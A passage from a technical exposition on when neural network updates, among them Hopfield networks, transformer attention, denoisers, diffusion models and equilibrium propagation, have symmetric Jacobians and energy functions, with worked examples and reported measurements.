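| 1 | (−0.762, −0.762) | 1.82 | (−0.762, 0.5) | −0.30 |
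| 2 | (0.909, 0.909) | 2.67 | (−0.762, 0.909) | −0.55 |
| 3 | (−0.949, −0.949) | 2.95 | (−0.949, 0.909) | −0.64 |
| 4 | (0.956, 0.956) | 3.00 | (−0.949, 0.956) | −0.65 |

When the two units update one at a time, they settle near (−0.958, 0.958), a minimum of E. When they update simultaneously, they approach a cycle between (0.958, 0.958) and (−0.958, −0.958), and E rises to about 3.01. The continuous flow, started from equal values, keeps the two units equal and converges to the origin, a saddle point of E.

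With symmetric weights, parallel updates can't do anything worse than this. Koiran (1994), in *Dynamics of Discrete Time, Continuous State Hopfield Networks*, proved under mild conditions that every trajectory converges to a fixed point when the units take turns, and to a fixed point or a cycle of length two when they update together. A short argument shows why longer cycles are impossible. For two states y and z, define

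L(y, z) = −z · Wy − b · (y + z) + S(y) + S(z).

For a given y, L is lowest at z = tanh(Wy + b), which is the state that follows y. Because W is symmetric, L(y, z) = L(z, y). Now let y, z and v be three consecutive states. Since v minimizes L(z, ·),

L(z, v) ≤ L(z, y) = L(y, z),

with equality only if v = y. So L falls at every step unless the state has returned to where it was two steps earlier. Around a cycle L must come back to its starting value, which means that it never falls, and the cycle has at most two states. The asymmetric ReLU layer that cycled through four states shows that the theorem needs symmetry.

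Parallel updates do lower E itself when inhibition is weak enough. The slope of artanh is never below 1, and combining this with L(z, z) = 2E(z) gives

E(f(z)) ≤ E(z) − ½ r · (I + W)r,

where r is the residual. If every eigenvalue of W is above −1, E falls until the state comes to rest. In the example the eigenvalues are 2 and −2.

### Attention over fixed patterns

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, process a list of vectors called tokens, and their *attention* operation lets each token draw on others. Each token has a *query*, and each token it can draw on has a *key* and a *value*. The output is an average of the values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query.

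Take the simplest version, in which a single state z attends to fixed patterns m₁, …, m_N that serve as both keys and values:

f(z) = Σᵢ pᵢmᵢ, with pᵢ = exp(β z · mᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β z · mⱼ).

The weights pᵢ are positive and add up to 1. A larger β concentrates them on the best match. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, derived this update from an energy that is, up to a constant,

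E(z) = ½|z|² − (1/β) log Σⱼ exp(β z · mⱼ).

Differentiating the logarithmic term multiplies each exponential by βmⱼ and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which leaves Σⱼ pⱼmⱼ. So ∇E(z) = z − f(z), and the update z ← f(z) is a gradient step of size 1 with no change of metric.

Each step also lowers E by at least half the step's squared length. This is because the Jacobian is βC, where C is the covariance matrix of the patterns under the weights pᵢ, and a covariance matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. By Gribonval and Nikolova's criterion, this kind of attention is therefore a proximal map.

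The update's fixed points depend on β. With two patterns on the number line, 1 and −1, the update is z → tanh(βz). For β = 0.5, the only fixed point is 0, the average of the patterns. For β = 2, there are stable fixed points at ±0.958, close to the patterns, and 0 is a maximum of the energy. Ramsauer and colleagues found three kinds of fixed point in general: averages over all the patterns, averages over a group of similar patterns, and states close to a single pattern. If a pattern is far enough from the others, one update from a nearby query typically lands very close to the corresponding fixed point. This matters for their comparison with transformers, which apply each attention layer only once.

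### Separate queries, keys and values

Ramsauer and colleagues match their update to transformer attention by multiplying the result by a value matrix. If the layer runs only once, the update before the multiplication is still a gradient step. In an iterated layer, the multiplied state becomes the next query, so the value matrix is part of the update being iterated.

Kim (2026), in *A Path-Space Formulation of Prediction in World Models*, worked out what happens to the Jacobian. Trained transformers compute the match between z and mᵢ as z · Mmᵢ, where the matrix M combines the learned query and key matrices. With values vᵢ, the Jacobian is

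J = β Σᵢ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)(Mmᵢ − Mm̄)ᵀ,

where the bars denote averages under the weights. This is a covariance between two different lists of vectors, and such a matrix is usually asymmetric. It is symmetric if each value vᵢ equals Mmᵢ.

Kim then ties the values to the patterns, vᵢ = mᵢ, and splits M into its symmetric part M_S and its antisymmetric part M_A. The asymmetry of the Jacobian then has two sources:

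J − Jᵀ = β(CM_S − M_SC) − β(CM_A + M_AC).

The second bracket comes from the difference between queries and keys. When C is positive definite, this bracket vanishes only if M_A = 0. It can make the state spiral. One example has β = 1, the four patterns (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), and an M with rows (1, 0.8) and (−0.8, 1). At the origin all four weights are equal, C is half the identity, and J has rows (0.5, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.5). Near its fixed point this attention layer is the rotating map, so no smooth metric turns it into gradient descent.

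The first bracket remains when M is symmetric, unless C and M happen to commute. Kim describes it as a leftover that no potential accounts for. In the ordinary inner product that is correct, but when M is positive definite a change of metric removes it. Let

E(z) = ½ z · Mz − (1/β) log Σⱼ exp(β z · Mmⱼ).

The energy's gradient is M(z − f(z)), so the update is preconditioned descent with the constant metric M. This means only the term from M_A is a real obstacle.

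Kim also simulated a noisy two-dimensional attention model with hand-set weights and measured its entropy production, which is zero for a process that looks the same when run backwards. Forcing M to be symmetric cut the entropy production from 3.82 to 0.19, about the noise floor of the measurement. In this model the symmetric part of M was a multiple of the identity, so the first bracket was always zero and the experiment tested only the second.

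### When every token moves

In self-attention, the patterns are also tokens, and the layer updates all of them. So the state is now the whole list z₁, …, z_N, and an energy has to account for every token's influence on every other token.

An energy exists under strong conditions. Suppose M is symmetric and the value that token j offers is Mzⱼ, and consider

E = −(1/2β) Σᵢⱼ exp(β zᵢ · Mzⱼ).

Each token appears in this sum both as a query and as a key, and since M is symmetric, the two contributions to the gradient are equal. The negative gradient for token i is therefore Σⱼ exp(β zᵢ · Mzⱼ)Mzⱼ. Attention moves the token in the same direction, but divides by Zᵢ = Σⱼ exp(β zᵢ · Mzⱼ) so that the weights add up to 1. Without this division, it would be a gradient flow in the ordinary metric. Because Zᵢ differs between tokens, symmetric self-attention is a gradient flow only in a metric that weights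 token i by Zᵢ and so changes with the state, as *Spectral Selection in Symmetric Self-Attention Dynamics* (2026) explains.

*Gradient Flow Structure and Quantitative Dynamics of Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2026) imposes the same two conditions on every attention head (one of the parallel copies of attention within a layer). It describes the tie between values and scores as its main idealization, since ordinary transformers learn the two independently. With small departures from the tie, the total energy still changes in only one direction.

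Most language models also break reciprocity. Each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so that the model can't use the words it has to predict. Earlier tokens therefore influence later ones but not the reverse, and the Jacobian of the whole sequence can't be symmetric unless no token influences another. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) gives a weaker interpretation, in which each attention or feed-forward sublayer takes a single gradient step on a suitable energy, with no iteration to a fixed point. But a chain of these sublayers, like other compositions of gradient steps, need not descend any common function.

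### The Energy Transformer

Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, went the other way: they wrote down an energy for the whole list of tokens first and took the architecture from its gradient. With one attention head, the attention part of the energy is

E_att = −(1/β) Σ_C log Σ_{B≠C} exp(β K_B · Q_C),

where Q_C is the query of token C and K_B the key of token B. It is low when each token's query aligns well with the keys of a few others. Token A appears in this sum as a query and as a key, so the gradient gives its update two terms. The first is ordinary attention, with values computed from the keys and the query matrix, so the model has no separate value matrix. The second term is new. It moves A's key towards the queries of the tokens that attend to A, in proportion to the attention they pay it. Ordinary attention lacks this return influence, and without it the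 energy need not fall when the layer runs repeatedly. The return influence also frees the query and key matrices to differ, because the second term supplies the missing transpose of M.

The rest of the transformer block has to change as well. A feed-forward sublayer normally uses one matrix to compute its hidden units and an unrelated one to compute its output from them. Hoover and colleagues make the second matrix the transpose of the first, which gives the sublayer an energy that is low when a token resembles a row of the first matrix. The block's energy is the sum of the attention and feed-forward energies, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients, and the block applies the two sublayers in parallel rather than one after the other, as a conventional transformer does.

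Layer normalization, which rescales each token to a standard size, takes over the part that tanh plays in Hopfield's network. The tokens x follow the gradient of E with respect to their normalized versions g:

τ dx/dt = −∂E/∂g,

where τ sets the speed. Layer normalization is the gradient of a convex function, so its Jacobian is symmetric without negative eigenvalues, and E can't rise. The energy is also bounded from below, as the tutorial *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) notes, so it must level off. Hoover and colleagues conclude that the tokens reach a fixed point. The inequality by itself proves a little less, because layer normalization practically ignores the length of x, and a token could keep growing while g and E stand still. Like Hopfield's proof, it also assumes continuous time, and the computer takes finite steps.

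On photographs with half the patches hidden, the trained Energy Transformer block filled in plausible content after 12 steps. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that the Energy Transformer was competitive on image completion and two graph tasks, and that for images it used far fewer parameters than a standard vision transformer. So a network can perform well under the constraints an energy imposes, at least on tasks like these.

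### Layers with tied weights

The trick of reading out through the transposed matrix works without attention too. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Induced Deep Equilibrium Networks*, build their equilibrium model, OptEq, from the layer

f(z) = Wᵀσ(Wz + Ux + b).

The Jacobian of f is WᵀDW, where the diagonal matrix D holds the slopes of σ. This Jacobian is symmetric for any W, square or not. If the slopes of σ lie between 0 and 1 and W never lengthens a vector, the Jacobian's eigenvalues also lie between 0 and 1, so f is the proximal map of a convex function by Moreau's criterion. Any fixed point of f minimizes that function, whereas a monotone operator network generally has no such function.

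Xie and colleagues also prove that any feedforward network can be rewritten, without changing its output, as a stack of layers of this form. The rewriting factors each weight matrix into the read-out of one tied layer and the read-in of the next, which at least doubles the width. If σ never decreases, each rewritten layer is the gradient of a convex function, so by Gribonval and Nikolova's result it is the proximal map of some possibly nonconvex penalty. Every such feedforward network is therefore a chain of exact minimizations, each with its own objective. If practically all networks have these layer-by-layer objectives, we learn very little about a particular network from the fact that it has them.

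For the deep version of OptEq, Xie and colleagues compose L of these layers and iterate the whole block. Each layer's output is a mixture, with weight α on f and 1 − α on the incoming state. The outputs of all the layers at a fixed point, written as one long vector z, satisfy

0 ∈ ∂Φ(z) + (I − P)z,

where Φ is a sum of convex functions, one per layer, and P shifts the layers round the ring by one place. With two layers, P simply swaps them. It is then symmetric, (I − P)z is the gradient of half the squared distance between the two outputs, and the fixed point minimizes Φ plus that distance term. With three or more layers P is asymmetric and the objective is lost, as it was for projections onto three sets. Xie and colleagues recover one only in the limit of small α, where each layer barely moves the state. Their deep models did outperform earlier equilibrium models on image classification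 and on labelling street scenes.

### Learning the energy itself

To get an exact gradient without restricting the weights, a designer can train a network φ that returns a single number and use −∇φ(z) as the step. The Jacobian of the step is then symmetric whatever φ has learned. Dai and Du describe how to add two separately trained energies, without further training, so that a state with low total energy meets the requirements of both.

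Training takes more computation because the loss depends on ∇φ, which the training algorithm must then differentiate. It would be simpler to train an ordinary network ψ to output the gradient directly. Saremi (2019), in *On approximating $\nabla f$ with neural networks*, asked how much such a network can represent if its Jacobian must be exactly symmetric.

The Jacobian entry linking input j to output i is a sum over all paths from j to i, where each path contributes the product of its weights times the slopes of its units. The entry linking input i to output j uses the same hidden units, and only the first and last weights of each path differ. Since the slopes change with the network's input, Saremi requires the products of weights to match path by path.

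With one hidden layer, each path passes through a single hidden unit. Matching then means that each unit's output weights are proportional to its input weights. OptEq and the Energy Transformer tie their weights this way. Different units can still respond to different directions of the input.

With two hidden layers, a path enters through unit m of the first and leaves through unit n of the second. The weight between m and n appears on both sides of the equation and cancels. What remains is that the output weights of n are parallel to the input weights of m, for every m and every n. All the input weights are then parallel to one another, so the first hidden layer detects a single feature of the input, however wide it is. The same argument works for any greater depth. The whole network reduces to

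ψ(z) = a · h(a · z),

with one direction a and one function h of a single number (the first dot multiplies the vector a by the number that h returns).

Cancelling the middle weight assumes it isn't zero. Suppose each unit of the first hidden layer feeds only its own partner in the second, so all the other middle weights are zero. If the outer weights are tied, the Jacobian is symmetric and the network can keep as many features as it has units. However, each pair then acts like a single unit with a more complicated activation function, so the second layer adds little.

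The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient of a scalar network, because that gradient isn't an ordinary feedforward network. If φ has two hidden layers, the formula for ∇φ multiplies the slopes of the first layer by quantities that depend on the first layer's output. An ordinary feedforward network adds weighted outputs but never multiplies two of them together.

Saremi also concludes that a plain deep network of finite width can't approximate such gradients. This goes further than the theorem, which covers only exact symmetry. On any bounded set of states, a wide enough plain network can approximate a continuous gradient field as closely as desired while its own Jacobian stays slightly asymmetric. The useful measurement for a plain deep network is therefore how far its Jacobian is from symmetric.

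## Whether training makes an update symmetric

Few architectures guarantee an energy function, so for most networks it matters whether training alone brings the Jacobian close to symmetric. That depends on which properties of the update map affect the loss.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

The loss of a deep equilibrium model depends on the update map f only through the fixed point z*, and many maps share the same fixed points. Take any invertible matrix A and multiply the residual by it:

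f_A(z) = z + A(f(z) − z).

The new residual is zero exactly where the old one was, so f_A and f have the same fixed points. But the Jacobian of f_A is I + A(J − I), which is usually asymmetric even when J is symmetric.

For example, let f(z) = Wz + q, where q is the input and W is the symmetric matrix with rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5). Let A have rows (4.56, 4.44) and (0, 1), rounded to two decimals. Then f_A(z) = Rz + Aq, where R, the matrix of the rotating map, has rows (0.5, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.5). The two models return the same output for every q, so they have the same loss on every dataset. However, f descends a quadratic energy, while f_A spirals into its fixed point and has no energy.

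Training doesn't move one towards the other either. The weights θ affect the output through dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂θ. For f_A, both factors gain an A, and the two cancel:

(A(I − J))⁻¹ · A · ∂f/∂θ = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂θ.

Suppose two copies of a model start with the same weights, but one multiplies its residual by a fixed matrix A. They receive identical weight updates as long as their solvers find the same fixed points, so the asymmetric copy stays asymmetric.

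In practice, however, a solver that stops early leaves an error, so minimizing the loss favours maps that converge fast. In the example, it favours the rotating map, which converges faster but has no energy. A given architecture may also be unable to represent f_A for most choices of A, but that restriction comes from the design, not the loss.

Even when f has an energy, the solver's steps do not necessarily decrease that energy. Newton's method takes the same steps for f and f_A, because A cancels there too. Broyden's and Anderson's methods also depart from plain iteration.

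### Why an ideal denoiser has an energy

Training can make an update symmetric if the loss compares the output of f with a target at every state and the ideal output is a gradient step. The best understood case is denoising. Looped transformers can learn gradient descent for a related reason, when their training task is to minimize a known objective.

Let x be a clean image, drawn from some distribution p(x), and let y = x + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance ν in every pixel. A denoiser f receives y and tries to return x. The denoiser with the least squared error returns the average of all clean images, weighted by how probable each one is given y. Write N(y; x, ν) for the probability density of y when the clean image is x. The density of noisy images is then

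p_ν(y) = ∫ p(x) N(y; x, ν) dx.

The gradient of the Gaussian with respect to y is N(y; x, ν)(x − y)/ν. Differentiating under the integral and dividing by p_ν(y) therefore gives

∇ log p_ν(y) = (f(y) − y)/ν,

because the weighted average of x is f(y). Rearranged, this is *Tweedie's formula*:

f(y) = y + ν∇ log p_ν(y).

The ideal denoiser is a gradient step of size 1 on the energy −ν log p_ν(y), so its Jacobian is symmetric. Applying it moves an image towards one that is more probable among noisy images.

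One more derivative shows that the step is never too long. Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, carry out the calculation for a common variant in which the model also rescales the image. Without the rescaling, the result is

J = Cov(x | y)/ν,

where Cov(x | y) is the covariance of the clean image given the noisy one. As with attention over fixed patterns, this makes the update a proximal map, and repeating it lowers the energy until the image stops changing.

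The ideal denoiser is exactly the attention update, with β = 1/ν, when the clean images are a finite set of equally likely patterns mᵢ, all of the same length. The weight on pattern mᵢ is then proportional to exp(y · mᵢ/ν).

A trained network only approximates the ideal denoiser. To see how the loss treats the error, split the network's estimate of ∇ log p_ν into a gradient ∇Φ and a remainder h that is not a gradient. *Generative diffusion models for lattice field theory* (2026) gives the resulting squared error as

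|∇Φ − ∇ log p_ν|² + |h|².

(When the loss averages over noisy images, the split is exact only if the remainder satisfies ∇ · (p_ν h) = 0.) The remainder can only add to the loss, so training should drive it to zero. After finite training it is still not zero, and the integral of the learned field between two states still depends on the path.

The loss penalizes the size of h, while the asymmetry error depends on its derivatives, and a small function can have large derivatives. For example, the remainder h(z) = (0.01 sin(100z₂), 0) never exceeds 0.01 in size, but it adds a term as large as 1 to the upper-right entry of the Jacobian. An excellent denoiser can therefore have an asymmetric Jacobian, and the only way to find out is to measure it.

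### Regularization by denoising

The founding measurement came from image restoration. Suppose that a camera or scanner records y = Kx + noise, where K is a known matrix, for instance one that blurs. *Regularization by denoising*, the method of Romano, Elad and Milanfar, looks for an image x that balances agreement with the measurements against the changes a denoiser f would still make:

(1/σ²)Kᵀ(Kx − y) + λ(x − f(x)) = 0,

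where σ² is the variance of the measurement noise and λ sets the balance. The first term is the gradient of the squared misfit, |Kx − y|²/2σ². If f is the ideal denoiser, the second term is also a gradient, by Tweedie's formula, and the solutions are stationary points of the misfit minus λν log p_ν(x). The method then has a genuine objective, though not the one that its inventors wrote down.

Reehorst and Schniter checked whether practical denoisers come close to this ideal. They took the central 16 × 16 pixels of 17 standard test images, increased and decreased one pixel at a time by a tiny amount, and recorded the change in every output pixel. This gives the full 256 × 256 Jacobian. The table shows each denoiser's average asymmetry error.

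| Denoiser | Method | Asymmetry error |
|---|---|---|
| Median filter | takes the median of each 3 × 3 window | 1.50 |
| BM3D | groups similar patches and filters each group | 1.22 |
| Non-local means | averages pixels with similar surroundings | 0.250 |
| TNRD | trained network modelled on a diffusion equation | 0.0378 |
| DnCNN | trained convolutional network that predicts the noise | 0.0172 |
| Wavelet thresholding | shrinks wavelet coefficients and transforms back | 5 × 10⁻²¹ |

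The asymmetry error is four times the antisymmetric part's share of the Jacobian's squared size, so it ranges from 0 to 4. It is about 2 for a large matrix of independent random numbers and 1.56 for the rotating map.

Each output pixel of the median filter copies one input pixel, so every row of the Jacobian contains a single 1. A copy adds nothing to the asymmetry if the pixel copies itself or if two pixels copy each other, and otherwise it adds 2. The filter's error of 1.50 therefore means that about three quarters of the pixels copy a neighbour that doesn't copy them back.

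In the formula Tan and colleagues give for non-local means, the similarity between two pixels is the same in both directions. The formula then divides each pixel's similarities by that pixel's own total, so the weights are generally not symmetric, as in self-attention. Wavelet thresholding has tied weights, Wᵀg(Wx), like a layer of OptEq, so its update is symmetric and its tiny error comes only from rounding.

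Apart from wavelet thresholding, the two trained networks come closest to symmetry. Tweedie's formula offers an explanation. It implies that the denoiser with the least squared error on Gaussian noise is symmetric, and the networks were trained to approximate that denoiser, while BM3D and the median filter were not designed to. The order of the two networks fits this explanation, since DnCNN has a lower symmetry error than TNRD even though only TNRD uses its filters together with their transposes at each stage, which favours symmetry.

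The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the comparison includes only two trained networks and no untrained one. DnCNN returns its input minus a prediction of the noise, so its Jacobian is the identity minus the predictor's Jacobian. If the predictor's output barely changed with its input, DnCNN's Jacobian would be close to the identity, and so almost symmetric, even without training.

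Reehorst and Schniter describe every denoiser in the table except wavelet thresholding as far from symmetric. That seems harsh for DnCNN, since the antisymmetric part makes up only 0.4% of its Jacobian's squared size. But a nearly symmetric Jacobian does not guarantee that a particular proposed objective is right. They also compared x − f(x) with the true gradient of the proposed regularizer, ½ x · (x − f(x)). The squared error, relative to the squared size of the gradient, was 1.76 for DnCNN and only 0.90 for the median filter. Most of DnCNN's error came from another false assumption, that the denoiser's output scales in proportion to its input. For the same reason, wavelet thresholding had an error of 0.38 even though its Jacobian is symmetric.

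One of their runs shows that an algorithm can converge without minimizing its intended cost. They restored a noisy photograph of a starfish with the method's steepest-descent algorithm, using the median filter as f. The residual, which is the left side of the fixed-point equation, shrank towards zero as it would for a successful optimizer, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed that the cost did not fall.

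Reehorst and Schniter argue that such algorithms restore images well because f(x) − x approximates ν∇ log p_ν(x), whether or not the approximation is itself a gradient. On this view, the algorithm searches for an approximate stationary point of a sensible objective, but its steps don't descend any function exactly.

### Measuring asymmetry without the full Jacobian

Estimating the Jacobian by changing one pixel at a time takes two evaluations of the denoiser per pixel, or 512 for a patch of 256 pixels. For a state with a million coordinates, it would take two million evaluations, and the Jacobian would have a trillion entries.

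Random vectors avoid this cost. Automatic differentiation can compute the product Jv for any vector v without building J, at a cost comparable to that of evaluating f. Ordinary backpropagation computes Jᵀv just as cheaply. Now draw the coordinates of v independently, with mean 0 and variance 1. For any matrix M, the expected value of |Mv|² is then the sum of the squared entries of M, because the products vᵢvⱼ average to zero unless i = j. Applying this to M = J − Jᵀ and to M = J gives the estimate

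asymmetry error ≈ Σ |Jv − Jᵀv|² / Σ |Jv|²,

where both sums run over the same random vectors. *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) uses a formula of this kind on image-generating networks.

For the one-way map whose Jacobian J has rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0, 0.5), the vector v = (1, 1) gives Jv = (0.7, 0.5) and Jᵀv = (0.5, 0.7), so the numerator is 0.08 and the denominator is 0.74. For v = (1, −1), the numerator is 0.08 and the denominator is 0.34. The ratio is 0.11 for the first vector alone and 0.24 for the second. Adding the numerators and denominators separately before dividing gives 0.16/1.08 = 0.148, which matches the true value exactly.

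There is also a version for networks that permit only forward evaluation. Graikos and colleagues approximate Jv by nudging the input along v and dividing the change in the output by the size of the nudge. This doesn't supply Jᵀv, but for two independent random vectors u and v the number

u · Jv − v · Ju

equals u · (J − Jᵀ)v, and its average square is again the sum of the squared entries of J − Jᵀ. The estimate is noisier, so it needs more vectors.

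Telling a spiral from gradient descent in another metric requires the eigenvalues of J near the fixed point, because no estimate of the asymmetry error can distinguish the two. Arnoldi iteration and other methods for asymmetric matrices can find the largest eigenvalues from products Jv alone. The simpler method of Graikos and colleagues would not reveal complex eigenvalues because it treats J as symmetric, although they acknowledge that learned denoisers are not perfectly symmetric.

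A more common mistake is to measure the symmetry error only for the full update z + g(z). When g is small, the Jacobian of this update is close to the identity, so the error's denominator is large and the error is small however asymmetric the Jacobian of g is. It is safer to report the error for the residual g as well, and to compare both errors with those of an untrained network.

### Diffusion models

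A *diffusion model* generates images by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it, using a network trained at many noise levels. The network may output either the denoised image f(y) or the *score* ∇ log p_ν(y), and Tweedie's formula converts each into the other. *Conservative Flows* (2026) notes that the Jacobian of one is symmetric exactly when the Jacobian of the other is.

However, the asymmetry errors of a denoiser and its score can differ greatly. The score's Jacobian is (J − I)/ν, where J is the denoiser's Jacobian, so when J is small, the identity enlarges the denominator of the score's error. For example, a denoiser whose Jacobian is a hundredth of the rotating map's has an asymmetry error of 1.56, but its score's error is only 0.00006.

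Lam, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Metropolis-Adjusted Diffusion Models*, measured the asymmetry of the score's Jacobian in a pretrained CIFAR-10 image model, using two random vectors at each of 16 states per noise level. The antisymmetric part held at most 0.66% of the Jacobian's squared size, an asymmetry error of 0.027. At the highest noise level it held less than two millionths of a percent, largely because the ideal denoiser hardly responds to its input when noise swamps the image. The score is then close to −y/ν, whose Jacobian is a multiple of the identity and therefore symmetric, whatever the network has learned about images. The larger values, at low noise, are more informative about training.

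Lam and colleagues tested whether they could treat the network as if it had an energy, although nobody had built one into it. Their method proposes a random change to an image, then accepts or rejects it based on the new image's probability relative to the original's. The network doesn't output probabilities, so they integrate its score along the straight line between the two images. If the score were far from a gradient, the result would depend on the path. On CIFAR-10, the approximate energy was good enough for this purpose. When they made the proposed changes four times larger, the usual measure of image quality (lower is better) rose from 1.97 to 7.27 without the acceptance step, but only to 1.99 with it.

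The true energy is known in one case from physics. In *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories*, Tan, Aarts and colleagues (2026) trained networks to generate configurations of a field on a grid. Without noise, the correct score is the negative gradient of the *action*, a function with an explicit formula in which neighbouring grid points influence each other equally. The learned score still had a small non-gradient part, far below the level of a random matrix.

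Training explicitly for symmetry reduces the asymmetry further. *Conservative Flows* adds a penalty on the denoiser's Jacobian for this purpose. *Matrix-Free Least Squares Solvers* (2025) compares unconstrained score networks with networks trained to be more symmetric, using three sets of points in the plane. The strongest method cut the normalized asymmetry by a factor of 12 to 28. The score error stayed about the same or rose slightly, from 1.57 to 1.63 in the worst case, while the fit to the data improved on all three sets. So ordinary training had left these networks much less symmetric than they could be, and making them more symmetric would have done little to reduce the squared error.

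The remaining part may have little effect on the images. According to *Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients* (2026), Horvat and Pfister showed that exact sampling depends only on the gradient part of the score. A remainder h with ∇ · (p_ν h) = 0 moves individual states but does not change the overall density. The same paper reports that Chao and colleagues found that asymmetry can degrade sampling. These results need not conflict, because the first applies to exact sampling and real samplers take finite steps.

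### Equilibrium propagation

Some learning algorithms work only if the network has an energy function. One is *equilibrium propagation*, which Scellier and Bengio introduced in 2017 to train networks that settle physically, such as electrical circuits. It computes the gradient of the loss by letting the network settle twice, without backpropagation.

Suppose that the network settles where its energy E(z, θ) is stationary, and let C(z) be the cost of the output. In the first phase the network settles freely. In the second, a weak force pushes the output towards the target, so that the network settles at a stationary point z_β of E + βC, where β is small. The learning rule is

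dC/dθ = d/dβ [∂E/∂θ at z_β], evaluated at β = 0.

To prove this, let G(β, θ) be the value of E + βC at z_β. Since z_β is a stationary point, small changes in z_β don't change G to first order, so ∂G/∂β = C and ∂G/∂θ = ∂E/∂θ. The mixed second derivatives of G are equal, and this equality is the learning rule. The proof requires z_β to be a stationary point, but not a minimum.

At θ = 1, E = ¼z² − θz is the energy of f(z) = 0.5z + 1, up to a constant. The free state, which minimizes E, is z = 2θ, so at θ = 1 the true gradient of the cost C = ½(z − 3)² with respect to θ is 2(2 − 3) = −2. Minimizing E + βC with β = 0.01 moves the state from 2 to 2.0196. Since ∂E/∂θ = −z, the estimated gradient is −0.0196/0.01 = −1.96. Averaging this with the estimate from β = −0.01 gives −2.001.

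The method needs symmetric interactions because the push at the output has to travel back through the rest of the network. An older extension to networks without an energy function, the *vector field* rule, reuses the same formula. Scurria and colleagues show that its error grows with the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian. If the Jacobian is entirely antisymmetric, the rule follows the gradient in the wrong direction and increases the cost function.

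Their correction adds a force during the second phase. The Jacobian of the network's dynamics at the free state z* is S + N, where S is symmetric and N is antisymmetric. The force −2N(z − z*) changes this Jacobian to its transpose, S − N, which the exact gradient requires. They also derive the same gradient from their doubled-variable energy. With the correction, a network can learn this way even if its own dynamics have no energy.

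The difference is clearest in a feedforward network, which has no backward connections. Under the vector field rule, the push on the output never reaches the hidden layers, so only the last layer learns. A network with one hidden layer of 20 units reached 64.3% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with this rule and 92.7% with the corrected method. A nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 89.7% with the corrected method, compared with 90.7% for backpropagation and 10% (chance level) for the vector field rule.

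Scurria and colleagues' results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, give no sign that an energy improves accuracy once learning no longer needs one. They compared networks with the same number of trainable weights. With Hopfield dynamics, symmetric networks reached 84.3% accuracy and asymmetric ones 86.8%. With a second type of dynamics, *predictive coding*, the figures were 84.8% and 86.2%. The asymmetric networks were more accurate even though their backward weights were random and fixed. The comparison is imperfect because the symmetric networks learned by ordinary equilibrium propagation and the asymmetric ones by the corrected method.

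In another experiment, all the networks started with symmetric weights. Ordinary equilibrium propagation keeps them symmetric by construction. The other two rules don't require symmetry, and the weights became asymmetric during training under both. The corrected method, which follows the exact gradient, reached the highest accuracy.

There was one case of movement in the other direction. Scurria and colleagues fixed the asymmetry of the connection weights in advance and trained everything else with the vector field rule. The Jacobian came out more symmetric than the weights, without any penalty to encourage this. The entry linking two units is their connection weight multiplied by the slopes of both activation functions, and a saturated unit has a slope near zero. Training appeared to choose states in which strongly asymmetric connections joined units with small slopes, so that they mattered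 less. (As printed, the ratio for the Jacobian lacks a factor of ½ that the ratio for the weights has, so the true effect may be larger.)

The learning rule is a more likely cause than the task, because the vector field rule is accurate only near symmetry. Its accuracy collapsed at an asymmetry ratio of about 0.5 (where 1 means entirely antisymmetric) when it could adjust only the input weights and the overall scale of the connections, and at about 0.8 when it could adjust all the parameters.

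The need to settle doesn't favour symmetry either. Scurria and colleagues argue this using random matrices. In their networks, each unit decays towards zero at rate 1, so the network is stable if no eigenvalue of the effective weight matrix has a real part above 1. If the entries of an n × n matrix are random and independent with variance s², its eigenvalues fill a disk of radius s√n in the complex plane. If the matrix has to be symmetric, its eigenvalues are real and range from −2s√n to 2s√n. With 100 units, independent weights can have a standard deviation of up to 0.1 before the network becomes unstable, but symmetric weights only 0.05.

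Asymmetry brings complex eigenvalues, which make the state oscillate as it settles. The argument covers only random weights, such as those at the start of training. It also concerns eventual convergence rather than single steps, since one multiplication can stretch a vector by a factor of up to about 2s√n with either kind of matrix. Still, contrary to what one might expect, randomly connected networks without an energy are more likely to settle than those with one, given weights of equal size.

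### Forces that are not gradients

Models of atoms show the problems that can arise when a learned field is only approximately a gradient. Chemists use neural networks to predict the forces on atoms, which in nature are the negative gradient of an energy. The traditional design predicts the energy and differentiates it. Some newer networks predict the forces directly, which avoids a backward pass, and rely on training to make the predicted forces nearly conservative. As with denoising, the target is a gradient, so the loss penalizes any non-gradient component.

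Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The Dark Side of the Forces*, tested whether this is enough. They found that energy conservation is hard for networks to learn, and that violations are hard to monitor and correct. Simulations of moving atoms became unstable in several ways. Convergence also became ill-defined in *geometry optimization*, which moves a structure's atoms until the forces vanish.

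A single particle in the plane is enough to show why. Suppose that the true force is −z, which pulls the particle towards the origin, and that the network predicts

F(z) = (−z₁ − 0.1z₂, 0.1z₁ − z₂).

The asymmetry error is 0.04, about the same as TNRD's. If each step moves the particle a short distance along the predicted force, the particle spirals into the origin and the relaxation succeeds. But this force has no energy function that could measure the particle's progress. Carrying the particle once counterclockwise around the unit circle yields 0.63 units of work, whereas a force derived from an energy would yield none. That is more than the 0.5 units of potential energy the particle has at that distance under the true force. A relaxation method that checks each step against an energy must get that energy from another source, and the energy's minimum may not be where the predicted forces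 vanish.

Methods that give the atoms momentum can fail altogether. Without friction, a particle of mass 1 under this force doesn't oscillate steadily around the origin. Its slightest motion eventually grows by 37% with each oscillation. Friction cures this only if its coefficient exceeds 0.1, the size of the antisymmetric term. Below that value the structure never relaxes, although the force is zero at the origin and only there. (If the true force were clearly stiffer in one direction than in the other, an antisymmetric term this small would do no harm near the origin.)

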